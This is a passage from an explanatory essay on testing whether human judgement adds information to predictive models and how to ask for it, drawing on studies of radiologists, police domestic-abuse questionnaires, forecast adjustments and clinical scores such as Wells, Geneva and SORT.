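A positive result from this method can come from people's skill or from information the model lacks. The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, which the models also had, so their advantage came from skill. A better image model might therefore replace their input. Radiologists also determined the "true answer" by vote, so some of the advantage could come from shared reading habits.

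A better model is realistic, because these eight are old. They were trained on a 2019 dataset, and researchers had tested them on these images by 2021. The experiment gives no reason to think radiologists would improve on a 2026 model in the same way.

The group's second experiment comes closer to a case where people have information the model lacks. People looked at photographs of teams who had just attempted an escape room, a puzzle game, and guessed whether each team had got out. The models used only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A predictor built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But among photographs that the predictor scored alike, people's guesses were still correlated with the outcome. They may have noticed something in the teams' faces or posture, although a current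 model given the photograph itself might detect it too.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur and colleagues studied the bleeding patients again. This time the class was all decision trees with up to three levels of splits, which gave seven groups. On 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within groups, so the physicians plainly knew something the models did not. But that knowledge made little difference for the average patient. Adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

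Physicians' knowledge may matter more for some patients than for others. One policy consulted the physician in only one of the seven patient groups and automated the decision for the other six, which contained 86% of patients. It would have hospitalised 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need it, while the physicians hospitalised 77.0% of them. However, its sensitivity was 97.4%, below the 99% minimum that clinical guidelines expect.

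### Newer tests, and whether the information changes a decision

Later studies have improved the methods more than the models. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared radiologists' written reports with five image models, including Inception v3, another older design. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. A radiologist writing a report during a patient's care may know why the patient needed the scan, so this comparison could reflect private information as well as skill.

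Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that all these tests measure the wrong thing, because information is worth collecting only if it can change what someone does. Suppose the ward sends a team to any patient with a risk above 20%. If a tick can move a patient's estimated risk from 10% to 15% and no further, it improves the prediction but never changes whether the team is sent. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's original decision after hearing the person's answer, so the value is zero unless some possible answer would make a different action better.

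One test of this covered five radiologists and five chest conditions, giving 25 combinations. On average, the radiologists' answers greatly improved the model's probabilities. When the threshold for acting was 50%, the answers also changed many decisions. When it was 83%, as it might be if false alarms were very harmful, the answers would not have changed any decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations.

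The same reasoning can help decide which images a radiologist should review. With a 50% threshold and time to review a tenth of the images, the best strategy was to pick those where an answer seemed most likely to improve the decision, which raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Picking the images where the radiologist seemed likely to add the most information raised it by 4.6 points. Picking those with risks closest to the threshold raised it by 7.4 points, and a hospital can do that without any data on its radiologists.

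The size of these gains reflects a weak baseline. The model was a DenseNet-121, a design from 2017. When radiologists reviewed half the images, the share of correct decisions rose by 33 points, so the model alone must have been wrong at least 33% of the time. A different model would change these figures but not the argument about thresholds. That argument applies only to one fixed set of actions. Two ratings might cross a threshold together even if neither does alone, and a hospital that ranks patients for limited beds has no single threshold.

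### What a questionnaire added to police records

A human report can look much less valuable when the baseline is stronger. Most police forces in England and Wales use a form called DASH when they respond to domestic abuse. An officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuse is getting worse, then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police about current or former couples. They tried to predict whether the police would record another incident with an injury or a sexual offence within a year, which happened after 11.8% of calls.

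The officers' grades had an AUC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing. Violence followed 15.6% of the cases the officers graded high risk and 11.5% of the rest. The researchers then trained models on the victim's answers and the officer's grade, on two years of police records about the couple, and on both together. They set the models to accept about ten false alarms for each missed case. The test set had 16,203 calls, and violence followed 1,917 of them.

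| Inputs | AUC, logistic regression | Violent cases missed, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and grade | 0.636 | 634 | 6,883 |
| Police records | 0.684 | 587 | 5,984 |
| Both | 0.706 | 561 | 5,720 |

The questionnaire looks useful when compared with the base rate alone. It raises the AUC by 0.022 over the police records and catches 26 more of the 1,917 violent cases, with somewhat fewer false alarms. Grogger and colleagues estimate that this would mean about 60 fewer missed cases a year across the force, and call the practical benefit fairly small. Whether 60 cases justify the time spent on the questionnaire is a policy judgement. The questionnaire also helps officers plan for the victim's safety, which these figures don't measure.

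Part of the explanation is that the form overlaps with what the police can look up. One of the strongest predictors on the form is whether the abuser has been in trouble with the police. Grogger and colleagues cite earlier research in which "no" answers to that question were wrong about half the time.

The study is weaker evidence about what officers notice, because nearly all the answers come from the victim and only the grade is the officer's own judgement. In a regression that included the answers but not the police records, a high-risk grade still raised the estimated odds of violence by about a third. So the grade, though almost useless by itself, seems to have contained a little information that the answers lacked. We can't tell from this study whether a form that recorded what officers saw in the home would do better or worse than DASH.

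### Running the test on a new input

A hospital testing its nurses' box should first build the strongest baseline model it can, using all the data it already has, including nursing notes, the timing of chart entries (which can itself reveal concern) and any bedside sensors. If the baseline is weak, the box may appear to add information that the hospital already has.

Nurses then fill in the box for a trial period, ideally before they see the model's score, so that it doesn't influence their answers. The hospital sets some patients aside for testing and uses the others to fit two versions of the model, one with the box and one without. All the records for one patient must go on the same side of the split, as Grogger and colleagues did with all the calls from one couple. Otherwise the model could be tested on patients whose records were used to fit it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025)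 uses a similar comparison, adding people's decisions to the model's features to check whether people have information the model lacks.

The box's incremental value is the difference between the two versions on the patients set aside. It is best to calculate this difference patient by patient and put a confidence interval around the average, because separate intervals for the two models can overlap even when one is reliably better. The hospital should also count missed deteriorations and false alarms at the threshold it uses. A simpler check is to take patients with about the same baseline risk, say 8% to 12%, and see whether those with a tick deteriorate more often. If this is true only in some risk bands, nurses may need to fill in the box only for patients in those bands.

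Getting outcome data is harder than the modelling. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If loan officers refused everyone who struck them as dishonest, the remaining data contain too few low honesty ratings to measure how well those ratings predict default. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, if it can afford the losses. A hospital can't withhold care in the same way, but it can choose an outcome it can observe for everyone. The bleeding study did this by counting returns to hospital among patients sent home.

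A decision can also change the outcome. If a high-risk grade leads to protection that prevents violence, the officer's correct warning looks like a false alarm. Grogger and colleagues retrained their models without the high-risk cases and got similar results, which is reassuring about the models but doesn't show how accurate the high-risk grades were. The AUC of 0.515 may therefore understate the officers' accuracy. A decision can also make the judgment behind it look more accurate than it was. In the bleeding study, only patients in hospital could have an urgent procedure there, so admission itself may have made a bad outcome more likely to appear in the data. A separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

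On the ward, ticking the box may prompt a doctor's visit that prevents the deterioration. The hospital can run the comparison twice, first counting patients who improved after such a visit as deteriorations, which overstates the box's value, and then as false alarms, which understates it. If the box improves the predictions even when these patients count as false alarms, the doctors' visits are unlikely to explain the result.

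## Choosing the question to ask

Once a trial has shown that staff know something the model lacks, someone has to decide what to ask them. Suppose a hospital schedules its operating theatres with a model that predicts how long each operation will take from the procedure, the patient's age and weight, and the surgeon's past times. The surgeon has met the patient and knows that an old operation elsewhere left a lot of scar tissue, which the database doesn't record. The hospital could ask the surgeon for any of the following.

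| Form of report | What the surgeon has to do | Where error enters | What the model can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forecast ("How long will it take?") | Weigh everything, including what the model already has | Inconsistent weighing of old and new information alike | The private information, blurred by errors about everything else |
| Adjustment ("How many minutes should the model add or subtract?") | Set aside what the model uses and put a size on the rest | Misjudged size, or a wrong idea of what the model uses | Direction and size, after reweighting |
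| Component ratings ("How severe is the scarring, 1 to 5?") | Judge one feature at a time | Different uses of the scale, or one impression spilling over into every rating | A separate weight for each feature |
| Flag ("Anything unusual? Yes/no") | Decide whether something is worth reporting | Different thresholds for saying yes | The average effect of past flags, but not the size of this one |
| Free text | Put the observation into words | Omissions and differences in vocabulary | Possibly the facts themselves, given enough cases to learn from |

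### Full forecasts

Asking people for a full forecast is the most familiar of these options, and it can work. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) compared models that predicted surgery duration at one hospital from physicians' forecasts, recorded data or both. The models that used both did best, but simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts did about as well, so the physicians may already have known most of what was in the recorded data.

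Experts can also improve a model that predicts more accurately than they do. *Predictably Unpredictable?* describes forecasts at Canyon Bicycles for products with no sales history. A machine-learning model had 24% less error than the experts' own predictions, and adding those predictions to the model cut its error by a further 14%.

A full forecast makes the surgeon repeat work the model has already done. People do this work inconsistently, as Goldberg's psychologists did with their test scores, and the forecast mixes that inconsistency with the surgeon's observation of the scar tissue in a single number.

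### Asking only for what the model lacks

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking instead for a *private information adjustment*, which is a person's answer to how far the model's forecast should move because of what the model cannot see. A simple version of their argument splits the length of the operation, Y, into three parts:

Y = M + P + ε

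M is what the recorded data imply, P is the effect of what only the surgeon knows, and ε is chance. A surgeon who gives a full forecast reports

D = M + P + e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ is random error in weighing the public information (the data the model uses) and e₂ is random error in weighing the private information. A surgeon who gives an adjustment reports

A = P + e₂.

The analyst knows M and can subtract it from D, which leaves P + e₁ + e₂. Both questions therefore give the analyst P plus some error, but the full forecast also includes e₁, the error the surgeon introduced by redoing the model's work.

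If P has variance V and the error in the report has variance E, the best weight to put on the report is V/(V + E). The variance of P that remains unexplained is then

VE/(V + E).

Suppose we measure time in units of ten minutes and P has a variance of 4, so private factors typically shift an operation by about 20 minutes either way. Let e₁ have a variance of 5 and e₂ a variance of 4. The error variance is then 9 for the full forecast and 4 for the adjustment. The remaining variance from private factors is 4 × 9/13 = 36/13, or about 2.8, with the full forecast and 4 × 4/8 = 2.0 with the adjustment. The typical error from private factors falls from 20 minutes to about 17 with the full forecast and to about 14 with the adjustment. Chance adds the same variance in all three cases.

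Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the benefit grows as people weigh public information more erratically and shrinks as they weigh private information more erratically. In the example, raising the variance of e₂ from 4 to 100 leaves about 3.85 of the original 4 unexplained whichever question the hospital asks, because a surgeon who judges the effect of scar tissue on the schedule that poorly can add little information in either form.

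The gap disappears if people are perfectly consistent, even if they are consistently wrong. If a surgeon always allows twice as much extra time for an older patient as the data justify, the analyst can estimate that error from past forecasts and subtract it. Only the part of an error that varies unpredictably from case to case cannot be corrected. The team's experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions. Surgeons with thousands of operations behind them may well weigh the public information more steadily than students do. If so, they would gain less from the new question.

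The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to P and to each other, and that the hospital has enough past reports to estimate how much weight to give a report. The assumption most likely to fail is that the surgeon knows what the model already uses. A surgeon who doesn't realise that the model includes the patient's weight may add 20 minutes for obesity, and the schedule then counts obesity twice. The analyst can correct for this if the surgeon does it every time, but if it happens only on some days, the adjustment contains e₁ again, and with a variance of 5 it is no better than the full forecast.

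The obvious remedy is to list the model's inputs beside the question. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers indirect support from experiments in which people saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for products. Showing them which variables the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut their error by 25%. A further intervention, which steered people towards departing from the algorithm only because of private information, cut error by 34%. These people were making the final prediction, so the figures don't measure how much better their answers would be as model inputs.

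An adjustment can also change meaning over several years. If the hospital adds scar tissue to its database, surgeons should stop including it in their adjustments, so answers from before and after the change mean different things. Asking surgeons to rate the scarring avoids this problem because the rating's meaning doesn't depend on the model.

### Sizes, directions and flags

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested ways to use an adjustment after someone has given it. In their first experiment, 353 students each forecast demand over 30 periods. The forecasting system used the exact upward linear trend in demand, but special events occasionally added 35 to 47 units. A message warned the students before each event and showed how large it might be. A second experiment, with 95 students, had noisier demand and events of 35 to 95 units. They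 then applied the same methods to the records of a large retailer, whose planners could adjust the forecasts of a machine-learning system.

*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application that reproduces the study, gives the average errors. It scales them so that 1 equals the average error, in the training data, of a forecast that repeats the previous period's demand. The experimental figures cover only the periods with special events.

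| Use of the person's answer | First experiment | Noisier experiment | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (system alone) | not given | not given | 1.02 |
| Person sees the system's forecast and sets the final one | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Full forecast, corrected for the person's past errors | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |
| Full forecast, averaged with the system's | 0.43 | not tested | not tested |
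| Adjustment, added as given | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Adjustment, reweighted using past results | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Flag for whether there was an adjustment | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Adding the adjustment as given did worse than letting people set the final forecast, although Brau and colleagues had expected it to beat the three methods above it in the table. Asking a better question helped only when a regression learned from earlier periods how much weight to give the answers.

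People can make their adjustments too large or too small. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, by Adam, Kuang and Xie, finds that professional economic forecasters overreact to private information for almost every variable and time horizon. Other research, cited in the patent application, finds that demand planners stay too close to the statistical forecast. A fitted weight can shrink the economic forecasters' adjustments and enlarge the demand planners'.

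The flag gave the regression only a yes or no, but it did as well as the full number in the first experiment, where the events were all of similar size. Someone who knew only that an event was coming, and assumed the average effect, would misjudge the effect by about 3 units on average. In the second experiment the average error would be about 17 units, which probably explains why the reweighted adjustment did better there. A flag is enough when events have similar effects, but scar tissue might add ten minutes or two hours, so the input should also include an estimate of the added time.

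The retailer's planners made the system's forecasts slightly worse by adjusting them, but feeding the same adjustments into a regression produced forecasts about 6% better than the system's. Planners chose one of ten reasons for each adjustment, such as a discount or a new store opening, and the team estimated effects separately for each reason. For the two most common reasons, discounted prices and phantom inventory (stock that exists in the records but not in the shop), a flag marking that a planner had made such an adjustment improved the forecasts more than the reweighted size of the adjustment did.

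The retailer's results call for caution for two reasons. First, the regressions also refitted the weight on the system's own forecast, so part of the improvement may have come from correcting the system rather than from the planners. A refitted forecast without the planners' answers would have been a better baseline. Second, the team derived the flags afterwards from whether a planner had changed the number, and planners who could only tick a box might tick it for smaller things.

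That possibility matters because small adjustments often make forecasts worse. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, describes a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in which small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to increase it. A question that asks people to flag something should therefore set a minimum size, as in "Do you know of anything likely to add or save at least 20 minutes?"

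A form can also ask for the direction of an adjustment, which is more specific than a flag but less specific than a number. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were accurate about whether to move a forecast up or down and about how far to lower it, but inaccurate about how far to raise it. A method that relied on planners only for what they did well performed about as well as more traditional methods, and it cut planning time by 38% in an online experiment. A form based on this finding would always ask for the direction, but would ask for the size only when the direction is down.

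People's adjustments can improve results even when they are used without reweighting. In a field experiment at a spare-parts chain, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that letting merchants change the forecasts fed to an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The experiment didn't test reweighting the merchants' changes, which might have raised profitability further.

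### Rating the parts before the whole

Adjustments and flags let the person decide what is relevant. Component ratings specify this in advance, which helps when people tend to form an overall impression first and fit the details to it.

In the mid-1950s Daniel Kahneman, a young psychologist in the Israeli army, redesigned its interview for judging recruits' fitness for combat. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit about a range of topics and then giving an overall impression, which turned out to be almost useless for prediction. Kahneman picked six traits, among them responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how punctual the recruit had been at work. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next, to guard against the *halo effect*, in which one good impression raises every other score.

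The interviewers protested that Kahneman was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, picturing the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. Kahneman later reported that the sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interview had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the overall score did just as well as the sum.

This complicates the lesson of Einhorn's study, in which the pathologists' component ratings were useful but their global judgements were not. A global judgement may be worth recording if people make it last, after they have gathered and scored the facts. But the army changed the questions, the scoring and the order at once, so its results cannot show how much the order contributed.

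They also don't show whether a model needs both. Suppose the six-trait sum and the closing score each have a correlation of 0.40 with performance. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, their total has a correlation of about 0.41 with performance, so collecting the closing score isn't worth the interviewer's time. If their correlation with each other is 0.50, the total reaches 0.46. The hospital can find out by collecting both for a while and measuring how much the closing score improves on predictions from the six-trait sum alone.

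Kahneman later worked with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony on a version for company boards, the *mediating assessments protocol*. For example, before considering an acquisition, the board lists the few factors that should decide it, such as the quality of the target's management. People use the evidence to assess each factor separately, where possible by comparison with similar cases, and nobody offers an overall opinion until all the assessments have been presented. The board then decides by discussion, which is still clinical combination. An organisation with enough past cases could keep the separate assessments and combine the ratings with a formula.

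### Reasons and free text

Two nurses could give a patient identical worry scores for the same reason or for different reasons, and the scores wouldn't show which. If both nurses are reacting to the patient's grey skin, the second score adds little. If one noticed the skin and the other heard the patient slur a word, the case for calling the team is much stronger.

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each expert's information as a sum of separate pieces, some of which other experts also hold. If the first nurse's evidence is a + c and the second's is b + c, they share c, and all the evidence together is a + b + c. If each reports a total of 4 and all the pieces point the same way, the combined evidence could be anything from 4 (both saw only c) to 8 (they share nothing). A *rationale*, which the paper defines as an explanation of the expert's private information,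 reveals the pieces, so whoever combines the reports can count c once. The paper shows that a series of experts pools its information faster and reaches a more accurate answer when the experts give rationales than when they give only their beliefs.

The same reasoning applies when the first "expert" is a model. A nurse who writes "slurring his words" adds information the model lacks, whereas "pulse racing" repeats what it already has. In this respect, a written reason serves the same purpose as a private information adjustment, but the nurse doesn't need to know the model's inputs because the analyst can discount anything the model already has.

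The advantage of asking for rationales depends on how the experts' information overlaps. If their pieces of information are independent given the outcome, their beliefs alone are enough. The theory also assumes that a rationale reveals exactly which pieces of information lie behind a belief, whereas a real note may read only "not himself today". Writing even that much takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues propose a reward scheme in which the person collecting the forecasts commits in advance to ignoring any that come without a reason.

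A program can turn a note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, for the model to use as variables. This keeps much of the note's detail, but a vector may have hundreds of entries, and a hospital with a few hundred relevant cases cannot estimate a reliable weight for each. A language model could instead read the note and fill in fixed fields such as "scar tissue: yes", which staff can check against the original. The retailer's ten reasons are a simpler compromise. Its planners could also give a secondary reason, but these were so often vague that the firm advised the researchers to ignore them, which suggests asking for only one.

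Free text is also useful before a form exists. If surgeons keep writing about scar tissue, the hospital knows to add a rating for it. The hospital should still keep an "anything else?" line afterwards, since answers to a fixed list of questions won't show what the list left out.

### Wording the item

An item should ask for something a person can see, hear or count, such as "Is the skin mottled?" "Is this patient likely to deteriorate?" calls for a forecast, and a nurse may reweigh the whole chart to answer it. An item should also cover only one thing. A yes to "Is the patient pale or confused?" could mean either, and the two may need very different weights.

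The question should also specify a time period. "Has the patient been confused at any time since the start of your shift?" is clearer than "Has the patient been confused?", which could refer to this morning or last winter. Questions about change need a point of comparison, which a nurse who met the patient ten minutes ago may not have. The system should also record the time of each answer, so that nobody fits the model to observations entered after the deterioration it was supposed to predict.

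Each point on a scale should have a description. If point 3 on a five-point frailty scale is labeled only "moderately frail", each nurse has to decide what "moderately" means. A description such as "washes and dresses alone but needs help with shopping" gives nurses the same standard to compare the patient with. The hospital still has to measure whether two nurses who see the same patient choose the same point.

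Finally, every item needs a "could not observe" option. For example, a nurse might check 100 patients for confusion at night and find 40 of them asleep. Suppose that a tenth of patients are confused, whether awake or asleep, and that 30% of confused patients deteriorate, against 5% of the others. The 54 patients the nurse finds lucid then have a 5% risk of deteriorating. The 40 sleepers have a 7.5% risk, because 4 of them are confused and nobody knows which. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the nurse will probably put "no" for all 94, and the model will give them all a risk of about 6%, which is too high for the lucid patients and too low for the sleepers.

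## Writing clinicians' judgement into a scoring rule

Several widely used medical scores include doctors' opinions, despite the advice to ask only for what a person can see, hear or count. Besides facts such as the pulse, doctors record what they think is wrong or how long they expect the patient to live, and the score converts the answer into points. Researchers have tested these scores on thousands of patients, so there is good evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of adding an openly subjective item to a formula.

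### Three points for an opinion

The Wells score, which dates from 2000, helps doctors estimate how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The usual symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. A CT scan can find the clot but exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye, so doctors estimate the likelihood first. *Treatment and analysis of a case of pulmonary embolism with pulmonary infarction*, a recent case report, lists the score's seven items.

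| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep vein | 3 |
| Other diagnoses less likely than embolism | 3 |
| Heart rate of 100 or more | 1.5 |
| Surgery or immobilisation in the past four weeks | 1.5 |
| Earlier embolism or deep-vein clot | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Active cancer | 1 |

The maximum score is 12.5. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, recommends a version with two categories. Above 4 points, an embolism is "likely" and the patient goes straight for a scan. At 4 points or below, it is "unlikely" and the doctor orders a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolved clot in the blood. If the test is negative, the patient doesn't need a scan.

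The doctor's opinion can decide which test a patient gets. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 110 and none of the other five factual items. If the doctor thinks pneumonia is more likely than embolism, the patient scores 1.5 points and gets the blood test. Judging embolism to be the best explanation adds 3 points, which brings the score to 4.5, and the doctor orders the scan instead.

The doctor's opinion changes a patient's category only when the other six items add up to between 1.5 and 4 points, whereas an override can change it for any patient. Someone with none of the factual items gets only 3 points, however convinced the doctor is. Someone with signs of a deep-vein clot and an earlier embolism has 4.5 points even if the doctor suspects pneumonia.

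Doctors partly base this opinion on signs such as the pulse, which the score already counts. *Influence of specific alternative diagnoses on the probability of pulmonary embolism* (Testuz, Le Gal and colleagues, 2006) gives figures from the study that produced the Wells score. The odds of an embolism were 6.2 times as high when the doctor thought other diagnoses less likely, and 4.6 times as high after a regression adjusted for the other variables. The drop reflects the overlap, and the 4.6 measures what the opinion added beyond those variables.

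Testuz and colleagues examined the same opinion in 913 patients at three emergency departments in Switzerland and France. Doctors recorded the most likely alternative diagnosis after getting the chest X-ray but before testing for embolism. Of the 299 patients for whom they had no alternative or thought it less likely than embolism, 48% had an embolism, compared with 12% of the other 614. Among those 614, the rate varied widely between alternative diagnoses.

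| Alternative at least as likely as embolism | Patients | Had an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety or another psychiatric condition | 55 | 2% |
| Chest wall pain | 149 | 7% |
| Heart failure | 52 | 13% |
| Pneumonia | 67 | 27% |
| Cancer | 22 | 36% |

The Wells score treats all these patients alike. If the form also asked for the name of the diagnosis, a formula could give pneumonia and chest wall pain different weights. But some of the groups are too small for that, and the cancer figure is based on eight embolisms. Testuz and colleagues also advise against skipping tests for patients who seem anxious, partly because nobody knows what made the doctors think of anxiety.

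### A score without the opinion

The 2006 revision of the Geneva score, the main alternative to Wells, was designed to have no such item. It uses eight clinical variables, including age over 65, an earlier clot and recent surgery. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, explains that variables independent of a doctor's judgement should be easier to use and give more reproducible results.

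Doctors' judgement can still affect a decision when the score leaves it out. The hospitals in the study by Testuz and colleagues used the original Geneva score, which is also objective, and let doctors override it when they disagreed. The Wells score records the same kind of judgement as an item worth 3 points, so researchers can check how often that judgement was right.

In 2013, Penaloza and colleagues compared both scores with unaided judgement in 1,038 emergency patients in France and Belgium, 31.3% of whom had an embolism. Doctors had recorded their overall impression of each patient's risk as low, moderate or high.

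| Method | AUC | Embolism among patients rated low risk | Embolism among patients rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 0.81 | 7.6% | 72.1% |
| Wells score | 0.71 | 12.6% | 58.1% |
| Revised Geneva score | 0.66 | 13.0% | not given |

The methods that used more judgement performed better, which suggests that the doctors had noticed things the scores left out. But NEJM Clinician points out that the researchers calculated the scores afterwards, while the doctors gave their impressions at the time. This may have disadvantaged the Wells score, since it is hard to reconstruct later how likely a doctor thought pneumonia was.

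Unaided judgement looks less impressive across the wider literature. In a pooled analysis of 52 studies with 55,268 patients, it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 51%. The corresponding figures were 84% and 58% for the Wells score with a cut-off of 2 points, and 91% and 37% for the revised Geneva score, which therefore missed fewer embolisms but raised many more false alarms. According to I.M. Matters' *Wells and Geneva scores evaluated for risk stratification for PE* (2015), the Wells and Geneva scores discriminated about equally well in primary care, but patients with a low Wells score were less likely to have an embolism than those with a low Geneva score.

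A more recent study, which seems to favour the scores, makes a comparison that is unfair to doctors. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* (Medson, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,566 patients who had a scan at one teaching hospital. Scans ordered on a "clinical hunch" found an embolism in 15% of patients, compared with 19% of those who qualified for a scan under the Wells score and 26% under the revised Geneva score. The patients who qualified included many at lower risk who had a positive D-dimer test. Medson and colleagues defined a hunch as a scan with no D-dimer test and no mention of a score in the record, so they were comparing a score plus a blood test with a doctor who had neither. The study also omits every patient whom a doctor correctly decided not to scan.

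Attempts to simplify the Wells score have kept the subjective item. The 2017 YEARS criteria retain only three of its seven items, including whether embolism is the most likely diagnosis. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* describes YEARS as probably preferable to strategies based on the Wells or revised Geneva score, because it safely reduces unnecessary tests. YEARS also changes how doctors interpret the D-dimer result, so this reduction isn't due to the subjective item alone. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer in the Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism* instead replaced the opinion with firm criteria for other diagnoses, but this did not significantly improve prediction.

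### Whether the score only repeats the doctor

Critics object that the item puts the doctor's conclusion into the calculation. *Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* cites Aberegg and colleagues, who complain that doctors have to decide whether embolism is more likely than all other diagnoses combined, which is much of what the score was supposed to help them work out. A doctor who already believes the patient has an embolism can tick the box, get a score of 4.5 and feel that a calculation has confirmed the diagnosis.

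The doctor's opinion belongs in the formula because its odds ratio fell only to 4.6 once the regression allowed for the other six items. If the opinion only repeated those items, the ratio would have fallen to about 1. But the critics are right that the total depends partly on the doctor's opinion, so when 3 of the 4.5 points came from that opinion, the score cannot serve as an independent check on it.

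The timing of the answer matters too. In *Performance of Microsoft Copilot in the Diagnostic Process of Pulmonary Embolism*, two investigators calculated Wells scores from published case reports whose full text they could read. They acknowledge that they probably knew the true diagnosis, which may have biased their answers to the subjective item. A score completed after the diagnosis is known will look more accurate than it would at the bedside.

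The objection applies more strongly to the Palliative Prognostic Score, which estimates how long people with advanced cancer will live. Scores run from 0 to 17.5, with higher scores meaning shorter expected survival. The clinician's own estimate of survival contributes up to 8.5 points. The rest come from loss of appetite, breathlessness, two white-cell measurements and a rating of how well the patient manages everyday life.

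Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, tested the score at 27 UK palliative care services. They had complete scores for 1,592 patients and compared the results with clinicians' own estimates of each patient's chance of surviving 30 days.

| Predicted chance of surviving 30 days | Patients and share who survived, by score | Patients and share who survived, by clinician |
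|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 794 (87%) | 790 (85%) |
| 30% to 70% | 655 (47%) | 593 (49%) |
| Under 30% | 143 (15%) | 209 (23%) |

Stone and colleagues found no advantage for the score, which had an AUC of 0.771, over clinicians' estimates. A near tie is expected because almost half the score's points come from the clinician's estimate. Grouping patients into three broad bands may also hide some of what the other items add. Stone and colleagues cite two studies that used the score's full range and found it did better than clinicians. In one, the score had a C-index (a measure like the AUC, but for survival times) of 0.64, against 0.56 for clinicians.

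Stone and colleagues also tested the Palliative Prognostic Index, which doesn't ask for a survival estimate. It correctly predicted whether patients would live for three or six weeks in 54% of cases, while clinicians were right in 63%. The clinician's estimate may explain why the Palliative Prognostic Score does as well as clinicians, but the two tools also differ in other ways. To measure how much the estimate adds, researchers would need to test the score's other five items with and without it.

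### Adding a forecast to an existing model

Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020) made that kind of comparison in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*. They collected data on 22,631 patients who had inpatient surgery during one week in 2017 at 274 hospitals in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Before each operation, the clinical team chose one of six ranges for the patient's risk of dying within 30 days, from under 1% to over 50%. Of these patients, 317 (1.4%) died in hospital within those 30 days.

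Wong and colleagues compared these estimates with the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a formula with six inputs, including the patient's age and the urgency of the operation. Even this "objective" tool includes a human rating. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* lists the ASA grade, clinicians' assessment of the patient's general health before surgery, as one of the inputs.

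The main comparison covered 17,845 patients whose teams had used no other risk tool, of whom 188 died.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' estimate | 0.886 | 0.858 to 0.914 |
| SORT | 0.900 | 0.877 to 0.923 |
| Both in one regression | 0.920 | 0.899 to 0.940 |

The difference between the clinicians and SORT could easily be due to chance, but the combined model was significantly better than either. Adding the clinicians' estimate to SORT raised the AUC by 0.020.

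The published coefficients show how the regression combines the two. If R is the risk of death and S is SORT's prediction in per cent, then

ln(R/(1 − R)) = −6.403 + 0.0403·S + c,

where c depends on the range the clinicians chose. It is 0 for under 1%, 3.074 for 5.1% to 10%, and 5.028 for over 50%. For a patient with a SORT risk of 5%, these three answers give combined risks of 0.2%, 4.2% and 24%.

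The middle figure is lower than both SORT's 5% and the clinicians' 5.1% to 10%. Both methods overestimated risk in these patients, and the regression corrected for this, which averaging the two could not do. Most of the improvement over the clinicians' estimates came from correctly lowering patients' predicted risk, which could free intensive-care beds for patients who need them more.

SORT seems to have surprisingly little influence on the combined risk. If the clinicians choose "under 1%", raising the SORT risk from 1% to 20% raises the combined risk only from 0.17% to 0.37%. This doesn't prove that clinicians are much better judges than the formula, because the regression uses SORT's risk as a plain percentage, so a tenfold increase from 0.4% to 4% barely changes the result. Using the log odds of SORT's prediction might have given it more influence and perhaps made the combined model better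 still.

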